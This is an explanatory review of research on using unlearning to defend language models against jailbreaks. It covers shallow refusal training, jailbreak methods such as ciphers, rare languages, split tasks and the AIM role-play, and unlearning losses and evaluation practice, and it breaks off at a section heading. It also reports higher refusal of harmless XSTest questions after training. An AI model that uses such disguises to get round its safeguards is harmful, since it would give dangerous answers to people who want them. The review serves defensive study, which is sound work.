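# Whether unlearning harmful knowledge reduces the success of jailbreak attacks

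## Jailbreaks, unlearning and the reason to combine them

A jailbreak prompt is text placed around a harmful request to make a language model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Unlearning is further training that lowers a model's ability, or only its tendency, to produce some chosen material. Since 2023, several research groups have tried unlearning as a defence against jailbreaks. They train a model not to give harmful answers, hoping that no disguised request can then elicit them. Whether this works depends on what the training changes inside the model.

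### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. After "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability sits on "Paris". For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

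$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

These probabilities come from training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages that matter here. During pre-training, the developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts such text well. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it for a shorter time on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chat model, fine-tuning includes training on demonstrations of good answers and usually also reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds they rate highly more probable. The model learns to refuse requests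 during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning of this sort can mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The corresponding base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When they made every answer from the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1% without any safety training. They also compared the probabilities the two models gave to each token of a harmful answer, and found large differences in the first few tokens but much smaller ones after that.

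Some invented numbers make the consequence plain. Suppose a harmful answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so that the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. Fine-tuning that pushes the first token down to 0.001 and leaves the other two alone cuts the whole answer to 0.0004, and the model looks safe. But if something in the prompt brings the first token back, the rest still follows with a probability of 0.4. (The models that Qi and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have made later ones refuse more deeply.)

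### How a jailbreak gets round the refusal

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not give away the endings of detective novels. The developer fine-tunes it on a few thousand versions of "Who did it?", each answered with a polite refusal. The chatbot then refuses a customer who asks outright. Another customer asks for a quiz with an answer key, for a reading group that has finished the book. Someone else asks in Morse code, or asks where each suspect is living in the last chapter. None of these requests looks much like the training questions, and any of them may get the chatbot to reveal who the murderer is.

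Real jailbreaks vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists harmful requests written in cipher or in languages that are rare in the training data, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts. Many leading models now resist most of these older methods, according to the report, but attackers keep finding new ones. Some attacks require only the ability to send the model text, while others require access to its weights, which the attacker uses to compute a prompt that works.

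Researchers score a defence by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce an answer a judge labels harmful. The judge may be a person, a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model. If an evaluator puts each of 50 harmful questions into 20 jailbreak prompts, and the judge labels 80 of the 1,000 answers harmful, the ASR is 8%. The ASR is based only on what the model wrote, an important limitation discussed below.

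### The argument for working on the answers

The common remedy for jailbreaks is adversarial training, in which developers collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse them. The defence tends to trail the attacks because developers need an example of each weakness before they can train against it. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) described the contest between attacks and defences as an endless game of cat and mouse, and attributed it to the harmful knowledge that remains in the model however well it has learned to refuse.

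*Safe Unlearning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also argues for removing harmful knowledge from a model instead of training it to recognise disguised requests. Requests can be disguised in endless ways, and nobody can train a model on all of them, but the answers they seek draw on the same material. A request for bomb-making steps inside a role-play and a request for them in cipher both depend on the steps being in the model. If the steps have been removed, neither request can extract them, and neither can a disguise that nobody has thought of yet.

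Zhang and colleagues offered some evidence for the contrast between questions and answers by plotting a model's hidden representations, the numbers that its inner layers compute from a text. Plain harmful questions formed one cluster, and adding jailbreak prompts moved them into new ones, whereas harmful answers to different questions stayed close together. This fits the argument well, but it does not establish that the answers come from one place in the weights, which someone trying to remove them would want to know.

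Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, give a reason to doubt that jailbreaks and plain questions depend on the same parameters. They took a model that had gone through Lu and colleagues' unlearning and compared the parameters that mattered most when a jailbreak succeeded with those that mattered most when someone asked the harmful question plainly. If unlearning had disabled a single store of knowledge that every jailbreak must use, the two sets should overlap heavily. In the middle layers they hardly overlapped. The successful jailbreaks relied mostly on parameters that the unlearning had not erased, and began to share parameters with the plain question only towards the final layers. Because Wang and colleagues looked at successful attacks, which had by definition got round the unlearning, the comparison doesn't show how many others the unlearning had stopped. Still, it shows that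 different prompts can lead to the same answer without depending on the same weights.

The argument also applies only to new jailbreaks that disguise a question covered in unlearning. It doesn't establish that the model will stop giving harmful answers to questions that unlearning didn't cover, which would need separate evidence.

### The first three papers

Unlearning as a treatment for harmful answers goes back to *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), from ByteDance's research arm. The paper mainly sought a substitute for RLHF, rather than a defence against jailbreaks, for developers who have examples of bad outputs but cannot pay people to write good ones. It reported better results than RLHF with 2% of the computing time. Yao, Xu and Liu acknowledged that their standard of success was modest, since they accepted nonsense as a response to a harmful prompt. One small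 model that they trained this way ended up answering harmful questions with blank space.

Their set-up uses two collections of examples, and later work kept both. The forget set holds the harmful examples the model should unlearn, typically harmful questions with harmful answers. The retain set holds harmless examples that preserve the model's other abilities. Without a retain set, unlearning damages those abilities too. Lu and colleagues showed that a model which had unlearned bomb-making without one could no longer list the ordinary uses of a common chemical. The original model had named nine, including fertiliser and food preservation.

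In *Eraser* (April 2024), Lu and colleagues adapted the method to defend against jailbreaks. Their starting model already refused plain harmful requests, unlike the one Yao and colleagues used, which had no safety training. They added unlearning to deal with disguised requests. They took the harmful answers for their forget set from a different, uncensored model, reasoning that answers to the same question resemble each other, so unlearning one should weaken the rest.

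Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University followed in July 2024 with *Safe Unlearning*, which drew attention for its result on new questions. They reported that training on 20 harmful questions, with no jailbreak prompt, reduced ASR from 82.6% to 7.7% on questions the model had not seen in unlearning. In May 2025 they renamed the paper *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, and it appeared under that title at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later that year. The new title shifts the emphasis from the method to this effect on new questions, which they call a ripple effect, in which a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb.

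### Removal and suppression

Yao and colleagues set out to make a model forget misbehaviour. The two later papers refer to harmful knowledge instead. Zhang and colleagues say they use the term broadly, for all the information a model needs to create a harmful response, and their two examples are the steps for making a bomb and a concrete racist joke. The steps are a fairly definite body of information. But a model could compose countless racist jokes from an ordinary command of language and a familiarity with stereotypes, so removing one joke hardly affects its ability to compose another. Zhang and colleagues encountered a similar difficulty. Their method did poorly on requests such as one for an article that plays down the death toll of a genocide, because there are so many ways to make up the content.

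Even for the bomb-making steps, the case for unlearning contains two claims. The first is that training removes the information, so nobody can recover it from the model. The second is that training suppresses the information, so the model still holds it but does not normally output it. In the bookshop example, removal leaves nothing in the weights that points to the gardener, while suppression leaves that information in place but makes the model very unlikely to write his name.

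Removing harmful knowledge and suppressing it would both lower the attack success rate (ASR), because the judge sees only the model's answers. A low ASR therefore can't show which of the two has happened. In *Eraser*, Lu and colleagues found that unlearning random data, unrelated to the harmful questions, also defended well against jailbreaks, though it reduced the model's general performance. That result doesn't show that the model lost its knowledge of bomb-making in particular. A model can fail to give a harmful answer simply because it has become worse at answering questions.

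Unlearning can promise protection against unforeseen disguises only if it removes the harmful information. If the information is gone and the model can't reconstruct it from what remains, no prompt can bring it out, so defenders don't need to test every disguise. If the information is only suppressed, protection depends on whether the low probability that training gave to harmful answers on some prompts carries over to others. It may carry over very well, but defenders would have to test this against one kind of attack after another, which is much like the work unlearning was supposed to end.

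Writers on unlearning have not distinguished very consistently between suppression and removal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes unlearning, within a single entry, as both actively suppressing harmful capabilities and removing them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by what their designers intend. It counts gradient ascent, which is roughly ordinary training run backwards and was the method Yao and colleagues used, among those that aim at removal, but concedes that irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a later survey, sorts methods by what they achieve and puts most gradient-based ones on the lowest of its three levels, behavioural suppression. The middle level is a partial weakening of the knowledge inside the model, and the highest is true forgetting, which the survey treats as an unsolved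 problem.

A stricter test is possible in principle. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", would reserve it for methods that aim to produce the model one would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. By that standard, a very low probability for a harmful answer is the wrong target, since a model that never saw the forget set might still give the answer some probability if the same information appeared elsewhere in its training data. Yao and colleagues had set this standard aside at the outset because retraining a large model from scratch costs too much and because they wanted to stop harmful outputs, whatever a retrained model would have done.

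How much the difference matters depends on what access people have to the model. Suppression could be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers and only lets customers send it text, provided it held up against every disguised request they try. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

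## Training a model to unlearn harmful responses

To train a model to unlearn harmful answers, a developer needs four collections of text (harmful questions, harmful answers, refusals and harmless dialogues) and a loss function, the formula whose value training tries to lower. This section uses Safe Unlearning as its main example because Zhang and colleagues also published results with parts of the method removed. Other methods use similar data but differ in how they make harmful answers less likely and in how many of the model's weights training can change.

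### Collecting the examples

For their 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful questions from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and left them undisguised.

The harmful answers have to come from another model, because a model that refuses a question won't produce the answer it is supposed to unlearn. Zhang and colleagues used a public "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3, which answers such questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question and kept the five with the least wording in common, as measured by BLEU, a score for the word sequences that texts share. In the bookshop example, most of the 20 answers might be "The gardener did it" in slightly different words. The selection would favour answers that give him away differently, such as through his motive or his missing alibi. Enough variety seems to matter more than a long list of questions. Zhang and colleagues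 found that having enough harmful answers helped, and gave 100 as an example, which could be five answers to each of 20 questions.

This recipe has no step for checking whether the harmful answers are correct. A small uncensored model can write bomb-making steps that sound confident but are wrong. Unlearning them lowers the probability of that text, but may not lower the probability of the correct steps.

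Unlearning uses harmful answers from an uncensored model, which may also explain why it makes harmful answers less probable when RLHF often doesn't. Meta fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 100,000 safety examples and then applied RLHF, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the model still assigned harmful answers a high probability. They suspect the order of training is the cause. This kind of RLHF penalises only answers that the model itself produces, and after safety fine-tuning it produces very few harmful ones to penalise.

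Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write a refusal for each harmful question. For Eraser, Lu and colleagues asked the original model the harmful questions and recorded its refusals, which preserves the model's tendency to explain why it won't help.

The harmless dialogues form the retain set. Zhang and colleagues used 500 ordinary questions answered by GPT-4, alongside 500 harmful answers and 100 refusals. Lu and colleagues used a narrower retain set, covering knowledge closely related to the harmful material. They had GPT-3.5 list the things named in each harmful answer, inserted each into one of ten question templates, such as what the thing is used for or where to find it, and recorded the original model's answers. The narrower set may not always be necessary. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with a general retain set, then asked 100 harmless questions that bordered on the unlearned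 material, such as one about legal uses of a VPN. Llama 3.1 gave useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral, another open model, to 99%.

Training on this much data takes little compute. In the 2025 version of their work, Zhang and colleagues made four passes over the examples in about two hours on three A100 graphics processors.

### Why gradient ascent fails

Gradient ascent, the method Yao and colleagues used in 2023, is the simplest unlearning loss. Write P(y_h | x) for the probability that the model gives a harmful answer y_h to a question x, and D_f for the forget set. The loss is the average log-probability of the harmful answers:

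$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,\,y_h)\in D_f}\log P(y_h\mid x)$$

Training lowers the loss, so it lowers these probabilities. But this loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The logarithm is about −7 for a probability of one in a thousand and −14 for one in a million. Training can therefore always reduce the loss further by lowering the probability of an answer the model would already practically never produce.

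Gradient ascent pushes hardest on the harmful responses that the model is already least likely to give. A model computes a raw score for every token before it assigns probabilities. If a token's probability is p, the slope of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. Ordinary training raises p, so the slope shrinks as the model improves. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the slope grows, from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.999 when p is 0.001.

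Gradient ascent also doesn't specify what the model should write in place of the harmful answer. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so any probability taken from a harmful token goes to other tokens. The loss is the same whether that probability goes to the first word of a refusal or to a stray bracket.

Zhang and colleagues tried gradient ascent on two open chat models with weak safety training, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, while keeping the loss terms for refusals and harmless dialogues. They measured the effect with perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one in four. On harmful answers, Vicuna's perplexity rose from 3.2 to more than 10²⁰. Both models frequently replied to jailbreak prompts with repetitive nonsense, so Zhang and colleagues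 didn't report attack success rates for them. The damage to ordinary answers was smaller, because the extra loss terms preserved most of the model's general ability. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared the model's answers to everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, Vicuna won 61% of comparisons after gradient ascent and 68% after Safe Unlearning.

### The Safe Unlearning loss

Safe Unlearning has one term for each kind of answer:

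$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_g + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

The general term, L_g, is the average of −log P over the harmless answers in the retain set, which is the ordinary training loss. The safe term, L_s, is the same loss on the refusals. Lowering these two terms makes harmless answers and refusals more likely. Lowering the harmful term, L_h, makes harmful answers less likely. The developer chooses the numbers γ and α, which set how much refusals and unlearning count.

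The harmful term replaces gradient ascent with a formula from negative preference optimization, an earlier unlearning method:

$$\mathcal{L}_h = -\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,\,y_h)\in D_f}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{P(y_h\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right)$$

P_ref is the probability that the model gave the answer before unlearning began, β is another number the developer chooses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a single answer, the expression simplifies to log(1 + (P/P_ref)^β). This loss approaches zero as P falls and can't go below it.

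For each harmful answer, L_h pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent does, but multiplies the size of the push by

$$W = \frac{\beta P^{\beta}}{P^{\beta}+P_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

With β = 1, W starts at 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, because P equals P_ref when training begins. Once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, W is 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or about 0.01. The push is then close to zero, and the other two terms drive almost all of the training. With a smaller β, the push starts out weaker but fades much more slowly.

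| P compared with its starting value | Gradient ascent | W for β = 1 | W for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 10 times smaller | 1 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| 100 times smaller | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 times smaller | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.033 |

At β = 0.1, the loss behaves rather like gradient ascent with a smaller step.

P is the probability of the whole answer, so a hundredfold fall requires only a small change per token. If the answer has 300 tokens, making each of them 1.5% less likely is enough. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained went much further. Vicuna's perplexity on the harmful answers reached 2.8 million, so a typical token's probability fell from about one in three to about one in three million. If β were 1 and P covered whole answers, W would be practically zero long before perplexity got that high. W would stay above zero for longer if β were smaller,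 or if the code averaged the log-probability over tokens instead of adding it up. Some of the fall may also come from training on other examples, since lowering the probability of one harmful answer tends to lower that of similar answers. Whatever the cause, a developer can't rely on the formula to stop unlearning at a hundredfold reduction, and should track perplexity during training.

### What goes wrong when a term is missing or weak

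Without the refusal term, training teaches the model to avoid harmful responses but not what to produce instead. Zhang and colleagues found that with all three terms, neither Vicuna nor Mistral produced the same token even three times in a row. When they removed the refusal term, 71% of Vicuna's responses and 95% of Mistral's contained the same token at least 50 times in a row. A judge that checks only for harm will pass such responses, so a model with this failure can have a very low attack success rate. Reading a few dozen responses is enough to catch the problem.

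Removing the retain term damages the model's general ability, though some tests barely show it. Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 90% to 4%, and Vicuna's from 68% to 33%. In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and two different tests. The model's score on MT-Bench, which grades written answers out of ten, fell from 6.78 to 3.23, but its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, fell only from 67.4% to 66.3%. A model can evidently still answer multiple-choice questions correctly when it can no longer write a decent answer, so a developer who checks only multiple-choice scores could release a badly damaged model.

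If the weight α on the unlearning term is too low, the harmful answers remain likely. Setting α = 0 leaves only the refusals and the harmless dialogues, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used this as a baseline, and Vicuna's perplexity on harmful answers rose only from 3.2 to 3.8. The model refused every plain harmful question from its training set but still answered 57% of the jailbreak versions harmfully, compared with 1.4% after Safe Unlearning. Testing with plain questions would miss this failure, but measuring perplexity on harmful answers reveals it without running an attack.

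All the trained models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions worded to resemble unsafe ones, Vicuna's refusals rose from 8% to 24% after Safe Unlearning, and Mistral's from 3.6% to 19.6%. Fine-tuning without the unlearning term gave even higher rates, 30% for Vicuna and 26.4% for Mistral, so the refusals in the training data seem a more likely cause than the unlearning term. Zhang and colleagues left the problem to later work.

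### Other ways to push a model away

Eraser keeps gradient ascent and adds a cut-off. In the formula that Lu and colleagues use, L_f is the log-probability of the harmful answers, and the other two terms cover the retain set and the refusals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\ \gamma + L_f) + L_h + L_r$$

Eraser's L_h is the retain term, not the L_h defined above. Once L_f falls to −γ, the first term becomes zero and unlearning stops, while the other two terms continue to repair the model. The threshold makes sense as an average per token. At γ = 2, a typical token of a harmful answer has a probability of e⁻², or about 14%, when unlearning stops, so Eraser's target is a much smaller reduction in probability than the one measured after Safe Unlearning.

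For the two repairing terms, Lu and colleagues train the model to reproduce the original model's full set of next-token probabilities, whereas Safe Unlearning trains it on a fixed text. They also put random strings before and after each harmful question, changing them on every pass, to crudely imitate jailbreak prompts. Under AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak, the attack success rate was 19.61% for the original Llama 2 model, 3.84% after training without the strings, and 0.57% after training with them.

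No AIM attack succeeded at γ = 3, but general performance recovered fully only at γ = 1 and 2. When Lu and colleagues removed both repairing terms, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell only from 63.76% to 62.24%. These benchmarks have the model choose among given answers, as MMLU does, so the true damage may well have been larger.

In a control experiment, Lu and colleagues found that gradient ascent on random tokens alone cut AIM's success rate to 5.38% but also reduced the model's general ability. When they restored the retain and refusal terms, ability recovered and the success rate rose to 19.03%, almost its original level, so the protection had come from damage to the model. When the forget set contained harmful answers instead, the protection remained with those terms in place. Anyone building such a defence can run the same control to check whether the content of the forget set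 contributes to the protection.

Unlearning can make a model less safe. Lu and colleagues took an earlier method by Yao and colleagues, which trains a model towards random responses, and applied it to Llama 2, which had already been safety-trained. On AdvBench questions, the success rate of the AIM jailbreak rose from 19.61% to 30%. One other attack also succeeded more often, while two succeeded less often. Lu and colleagues suspected that the random responses caused the increases. Song and colleagues reported at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 that unlearning aimed at the wrong target can weaken a model's safety.

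Direct preference optimization (DPO) was not designed for unlearning at all. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one not. With the refusal y_s as the preferred answer and everything conditional on the question, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P(y_s)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s)} - \beta\log\frac{P(y_h)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h)}\right)$$

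Deleting the refusal part of DPO's loss leaves the unlearning term of Safe Unlearning. Unlike Safe Unlearning, DPO depends only on the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer. Suppose the refusal becomes ten times less likely and the harmful answer a thousand times less likely. The gap has widened a hundredfold, so with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, although the model is now less likely to refuse. The probability that both answers lost has gone to other text. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO often did make refusals less likely, and the models then answered jailbreak prompts with nonsense.

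How far DPO lowers the probability of the harmful answer depends on β. With β = 1, the training pressure nearly vanishes once the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's has grown a hundredfold, which the model can achieve mostly by making the refusal more likely. With β = 0.1, the ratio has to grow by a factor of about 10²⁰ before the pressure becomes as weak. Since no probability can exceed 1, a refusal that started at one in a thousand can become at most a thousand times more likely, so the harmful answer would have to become at least 10¹⁷ times less likely. DPO with a large β may therefore teach little more than a preference for refusing, but with a small β it can lower the probability of harmful answers as drastically as a method built for unlearning.

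RMU and Circuit Breaker, both from 2024, work on the model's hidden representations, also called hidden states. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) picks a random direction u before training and a number c for how far to go in that direction. It then trains the model so that harmful text produces the hidden state c·u at a chosen layer, while harmless text keeps the state it had before:

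$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

Here h is the hidden state in the model being trained, h₀ is the hidden state in the original model, x_f is harmful text and x_r is harmless text. If training succeeds, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for every harmful text, so they have little information for producing an answer.

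Circuit Breaker trains the model until its hidden state for harmful text is at right angles to the original one, without setting a fixed target for the new state. It uses the loss max(0, cos(h₀, h)), where h₀ is the original state and h is the new one. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each state had only two numbers, an original state of (3, 4) and a new one of (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the loss would be zero. As in RMU, a second loss term keeps the states for harmless text near their old values.

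Moving a model's hidden states away from harmful content doesn't determine what the model writes instead. Zhang and colleagues found that Circuit Breaker, which uses this method, produced nonsense more often than Safe Unlearning, including long strings of fragments in place of refusals. This output doesn't help an attacker, but it is a poor reply to a user whose harmless question triggers it.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless class Circuit Breaker as unlearning. They distinguish methods that only teach safe responses from methods that also train the model away from harmful ones, and in their 2024 tests they treated high perplexity on harmful answers as evidence of enough unlearning. By that measure DPO belongs with Safe Unlearning, since it raised Vicuna's perplexity to about 15,000, while Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training doesn't qualify because the model's perplexity stayed at 3.2. This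 is a reasonable way to group training methods, but a model that only suppresses harmful answers would also count as having unlearned them.

### Choosing which weights to change

Safe Unlearning and Eraser don't try to locate the parameters responsible for a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues call such methods global and contrast them with selective methods, which look for those parameters first and update only those, in the hope that a narrower change will do less unintended damage.

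Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU; Shi and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect useful knowledge during unlearning. According to the summary in *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), CKU identifies neurons that are important for this knowledge and prunes their gradients, so that training does not change them. The risk is that the same neurons also support a harmful answer, which would then be protected too.

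SafeLLM looks for the source of harmful words. Li and colleagues have the model answer a prompt, then score the answer's harmfulness with both an outside classifier and the model itself. If the score is above a threshold, they search for the token most responsible. They treat the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, as a kind of lookup table. An incoming pattern matches some entries more strongly than others, and each match adds to the probability of certain next tokens. They add up these contributions, choose the token with the highest total, then switch off one layer at a time to see which makes that token's probability fall the most.

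In the bookshop example, the token might be "gardener", and the search would lead to the layer that supplies it after "the murderer was the". Li and colleagues then compute a change Δ to that layer's weight matrix M:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (M+\Delta)K_h - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \Delta K_c\rVert \le \theta\,\lVert K_c\rVert$$

K_h holds the patterns that come before the harmful token, V holds the outputs that should replace the current ones, and K_c holds the patterns from harmless text. The first part makes the layer respond differently to the question of who the murderer was. The constraint uses θ to limit how much the layer's response to ordinary questions about gardeners can change.

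Loosening the limit θ removes more harmful responses but can also make the model less capable. With θ = 0.1, Vicuna still gave harmful answers to 18.4% of attacks. At 0.2, the figure was 3.1%, with no loss on AlpacaEval. At 0.5, it fell to 1.3%, but the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 45.8%, from 66.6% for the original model. Li and colleagues therefore set θ automatically, slightly above the amount of change that an unconstrained update would cause.

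The shape of this trade-off is plausible, but I would not lean on the exact figures.

Li and colleagues report that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 37% of plain harmful questions harmfully, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0%. The rest of the Llama row in Li and colleagues' table closely matches the row Zhang and colleagues had published for Mistral. Li and colleagues also give two success rates for the same version of their detector, 5.9% in the text and 6.3% in the table. The evidence supporting the search for responsible layers comes from 2,000 harmful words, but dangerous instructions can consist almost entirely of ordinary words.

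JPU (Jailbreak Path Unlearning) selects the weights to change based on successful attacks, because Wang and colleagues had found that jailbreaks bypass the parameters that earlier unlearning erased. They first build a store of jailbreak prompts by applying 200 templates and strategies to questions from a 50-question subset of AdvBench. In each round, they draw a batch from the store and measure the current model's loss on a standard refusal. If the loss for a prompt is above 0.5, the model isn't refusing reliably, so they keep the prompt and create variants of it. They discard prompts the model already resists.

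Wang and colleagues then identify which connections contribute most to a successful jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks often make a model begin with "Sure", so they take the model's score for that token and work backwards through the feed-forward layers, estimating how much each connection contributed. They subtract the contributions the same connections make on harmless text, then select the highest-scoring connections for updating. The update uses three losses. The first trains the model to refuse, the second pulls its hidden states towards the average state for safe behaviour, and the third preserves performance on harmless text. They chose not to delete the connections, arguing that deletion could harm general performance and wouldn't teach the model a constructive reply.

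None of JPU's three losses directly lowers the probability of a harmful answer, so JPU is closer to adversarial training confined to selected weights than to unlearning, as Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two. It also needs jailbreak prompts that work on the current model, whereas the main attraction of Safe Unlearning was that it needed no jailbreak prompts.

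## Choosing unseen requests, attacks and a baseline for the test

The case for Safe Unlearning rests on requests the model did not meet in training. A jailbreak request has two parts, the harmful question and the jailbreak prompt around it, and either part can be new. In the bookshop example, suppose the developer made the chatbot unlearn the endings of 100 novels, using only the plain question "Who did it?". That leaves four cases to test:

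| | Plain question, as in training | New jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Novel on the training list | "Who did it?" | A quiz on that novel, with an answer key |
| Another novel | "Who did it?" | A quiz on the other novel, with an answer key |

A plain question about a novel on the list only checks that the training worked. A disguised version of that question tests the original argument for unlearning, that a model which has lost an answer can't give it under any wording. A plain question about another novel tests whether the effect spreads to answers outside the forget set. The result for a disguised question about another novel depends on both, and attackers can send such questions.

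An evaluator should report the four rates separately, because a good average can come mostly from the easy cases. For MIX-JAIL, the largest test in JPU, Wang and colleagues applied 1,481 jailbreak prompts and suffixes to 50 AdvBench questions and kept about 70,000 of the resulting requests. They had drawn JPU's training questions from the same 50, and its training prompts from five of the six attack methods in the test. They kept the individual templates separate, so the test measures how JPU handles familiar questions in new examples of mostly familiar attacks. Three of the six methods supplied 97% of the test's prompts, so the average barely reflects the other three.

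### How new the questions are

In the 2024 version of their work, Zhang and colleagues trained on AdvBench questions and tested on 317 new ones, 100 from GPTFuzzer, a project that generates jailbreak prompts automatically, and 217 from the WildAttack collection. They asked each question plainly and in 20 jailbreak prompts, which makes 21 queries per question and 6,657 for the new questions, about three-fifths of their 10,857 queries. That total equals 517 questions at 21 queries each, so it appears to cover another 200 questions, including those used in training. Adding more jailbreak prompts would increase the number of queries, but the test would still cover only 317 new questions.

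To show that these questions differed from the training questions, Zhang and colleagues compared the embeddings of both, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The training questions had a mean similarity of 0.43 to one another, but 0.26 to the GPTFuzzer questions and 0.28 to the WildAttack questions. By their criterion, 6 GPTFuzzer questions (6.0%) and 17 WildAttack questions (7.8%) were similar to training questions.

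That overlap is too small to explain the main result. Even if the ASR on those 23 questions had fallen from 100% to zero, that would account for only about 7 points of the 75-point fall in the overall rate. However, the comparison used only 20 of the 100 training questions. This suits the main result, which came from training on 20 questions, but for a model trained on all 100, the share of test questions with a close match would be at least as high. Comparing questions would also miss cases where two questions on different subjects call for some of the same steps, such as using a false ID.

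The 2025 version of *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, by Zhang and colleagues, takes all its main questions from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). *HarmBench* contains 510 harmful requests, including 200 "standard behaviours" that need no background text or image. Zhang and colleagues randomly picked 100 of these 200 for training and tested on the other 100. They call the test requests out-of-distribution (OOD) and point out that HarmBench's creators took care to keep the requests distinct.

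Using distinct requests helps keep near-copies of training requests out of the test set, but a random split still gives both halves the same authors, the same style and roughly the same mix of subjects. Random splitting is the usual way to get training and test data from the same distribution, so "unseen" would be a more accurate label than "OOD". The training half included requests about buying a handgun illegally and contaminating a city's water supply, and the test half included one about smuggling a bomb through an airport. Success on this test is evidence that unlearning extends to new questions about familiar kinds of harm. It is weaker evidence for the step from theft to bomb-making in the paper's title, because the model had unlearned answers about weapons as well as theft.

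A more direct test would leave a whole subject out of training. HarmBench sorts its requests into seven subjects, including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, so a developer could exclude one from the forget set and test on it. The 2025 version does test on questions further from the training data, using 240 from AIR-Bench 2024, whose 16 risk categories come from regulations and policy documents. Unlearning did noticeably worse on some of those categories.

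Questions from two different collections can still be similar. Mazeika and colleagues modelled their standard behaviours partly on AdvBench, so training on one and testing on the other gives less of a difference than two unrelated collections would. AdvBench also contains duplicates and near-duplicates, so a random split of its full 520 questions would probably put near-copies on both sides. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, avoided these duplicates by using a 50-question subset that earlier researchers had cleaned.

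HarmBench has an official split of 100 validation requests and 410 test requests. Its rules forbid developers from tuning a defence on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. A random half of the standard behaviours will almost certainly contain some official test requests. Models trained on the same half can still be validly compared with each other, but their results are hard to compare with those of researchers who followed the rules.

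The 200 standard behaviours also leave out HarmBench's 100 "contextual" requests, which come with background text. One, for example, gives a voter's personal details and asks for an email that would mislead her. These requests could be especially hard for unlearning because much of the information is already in the prompt, so the model has less to forget. Mazeika and colleagues found considerably higher attack success on contextual requests than on the other text requests. Contextual requests may also matter more in practice. For the HarmBench paper, one author searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several sets, and found answers for half of the AdvBench sample but none of the contextual sample.

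### Which questions to leave out

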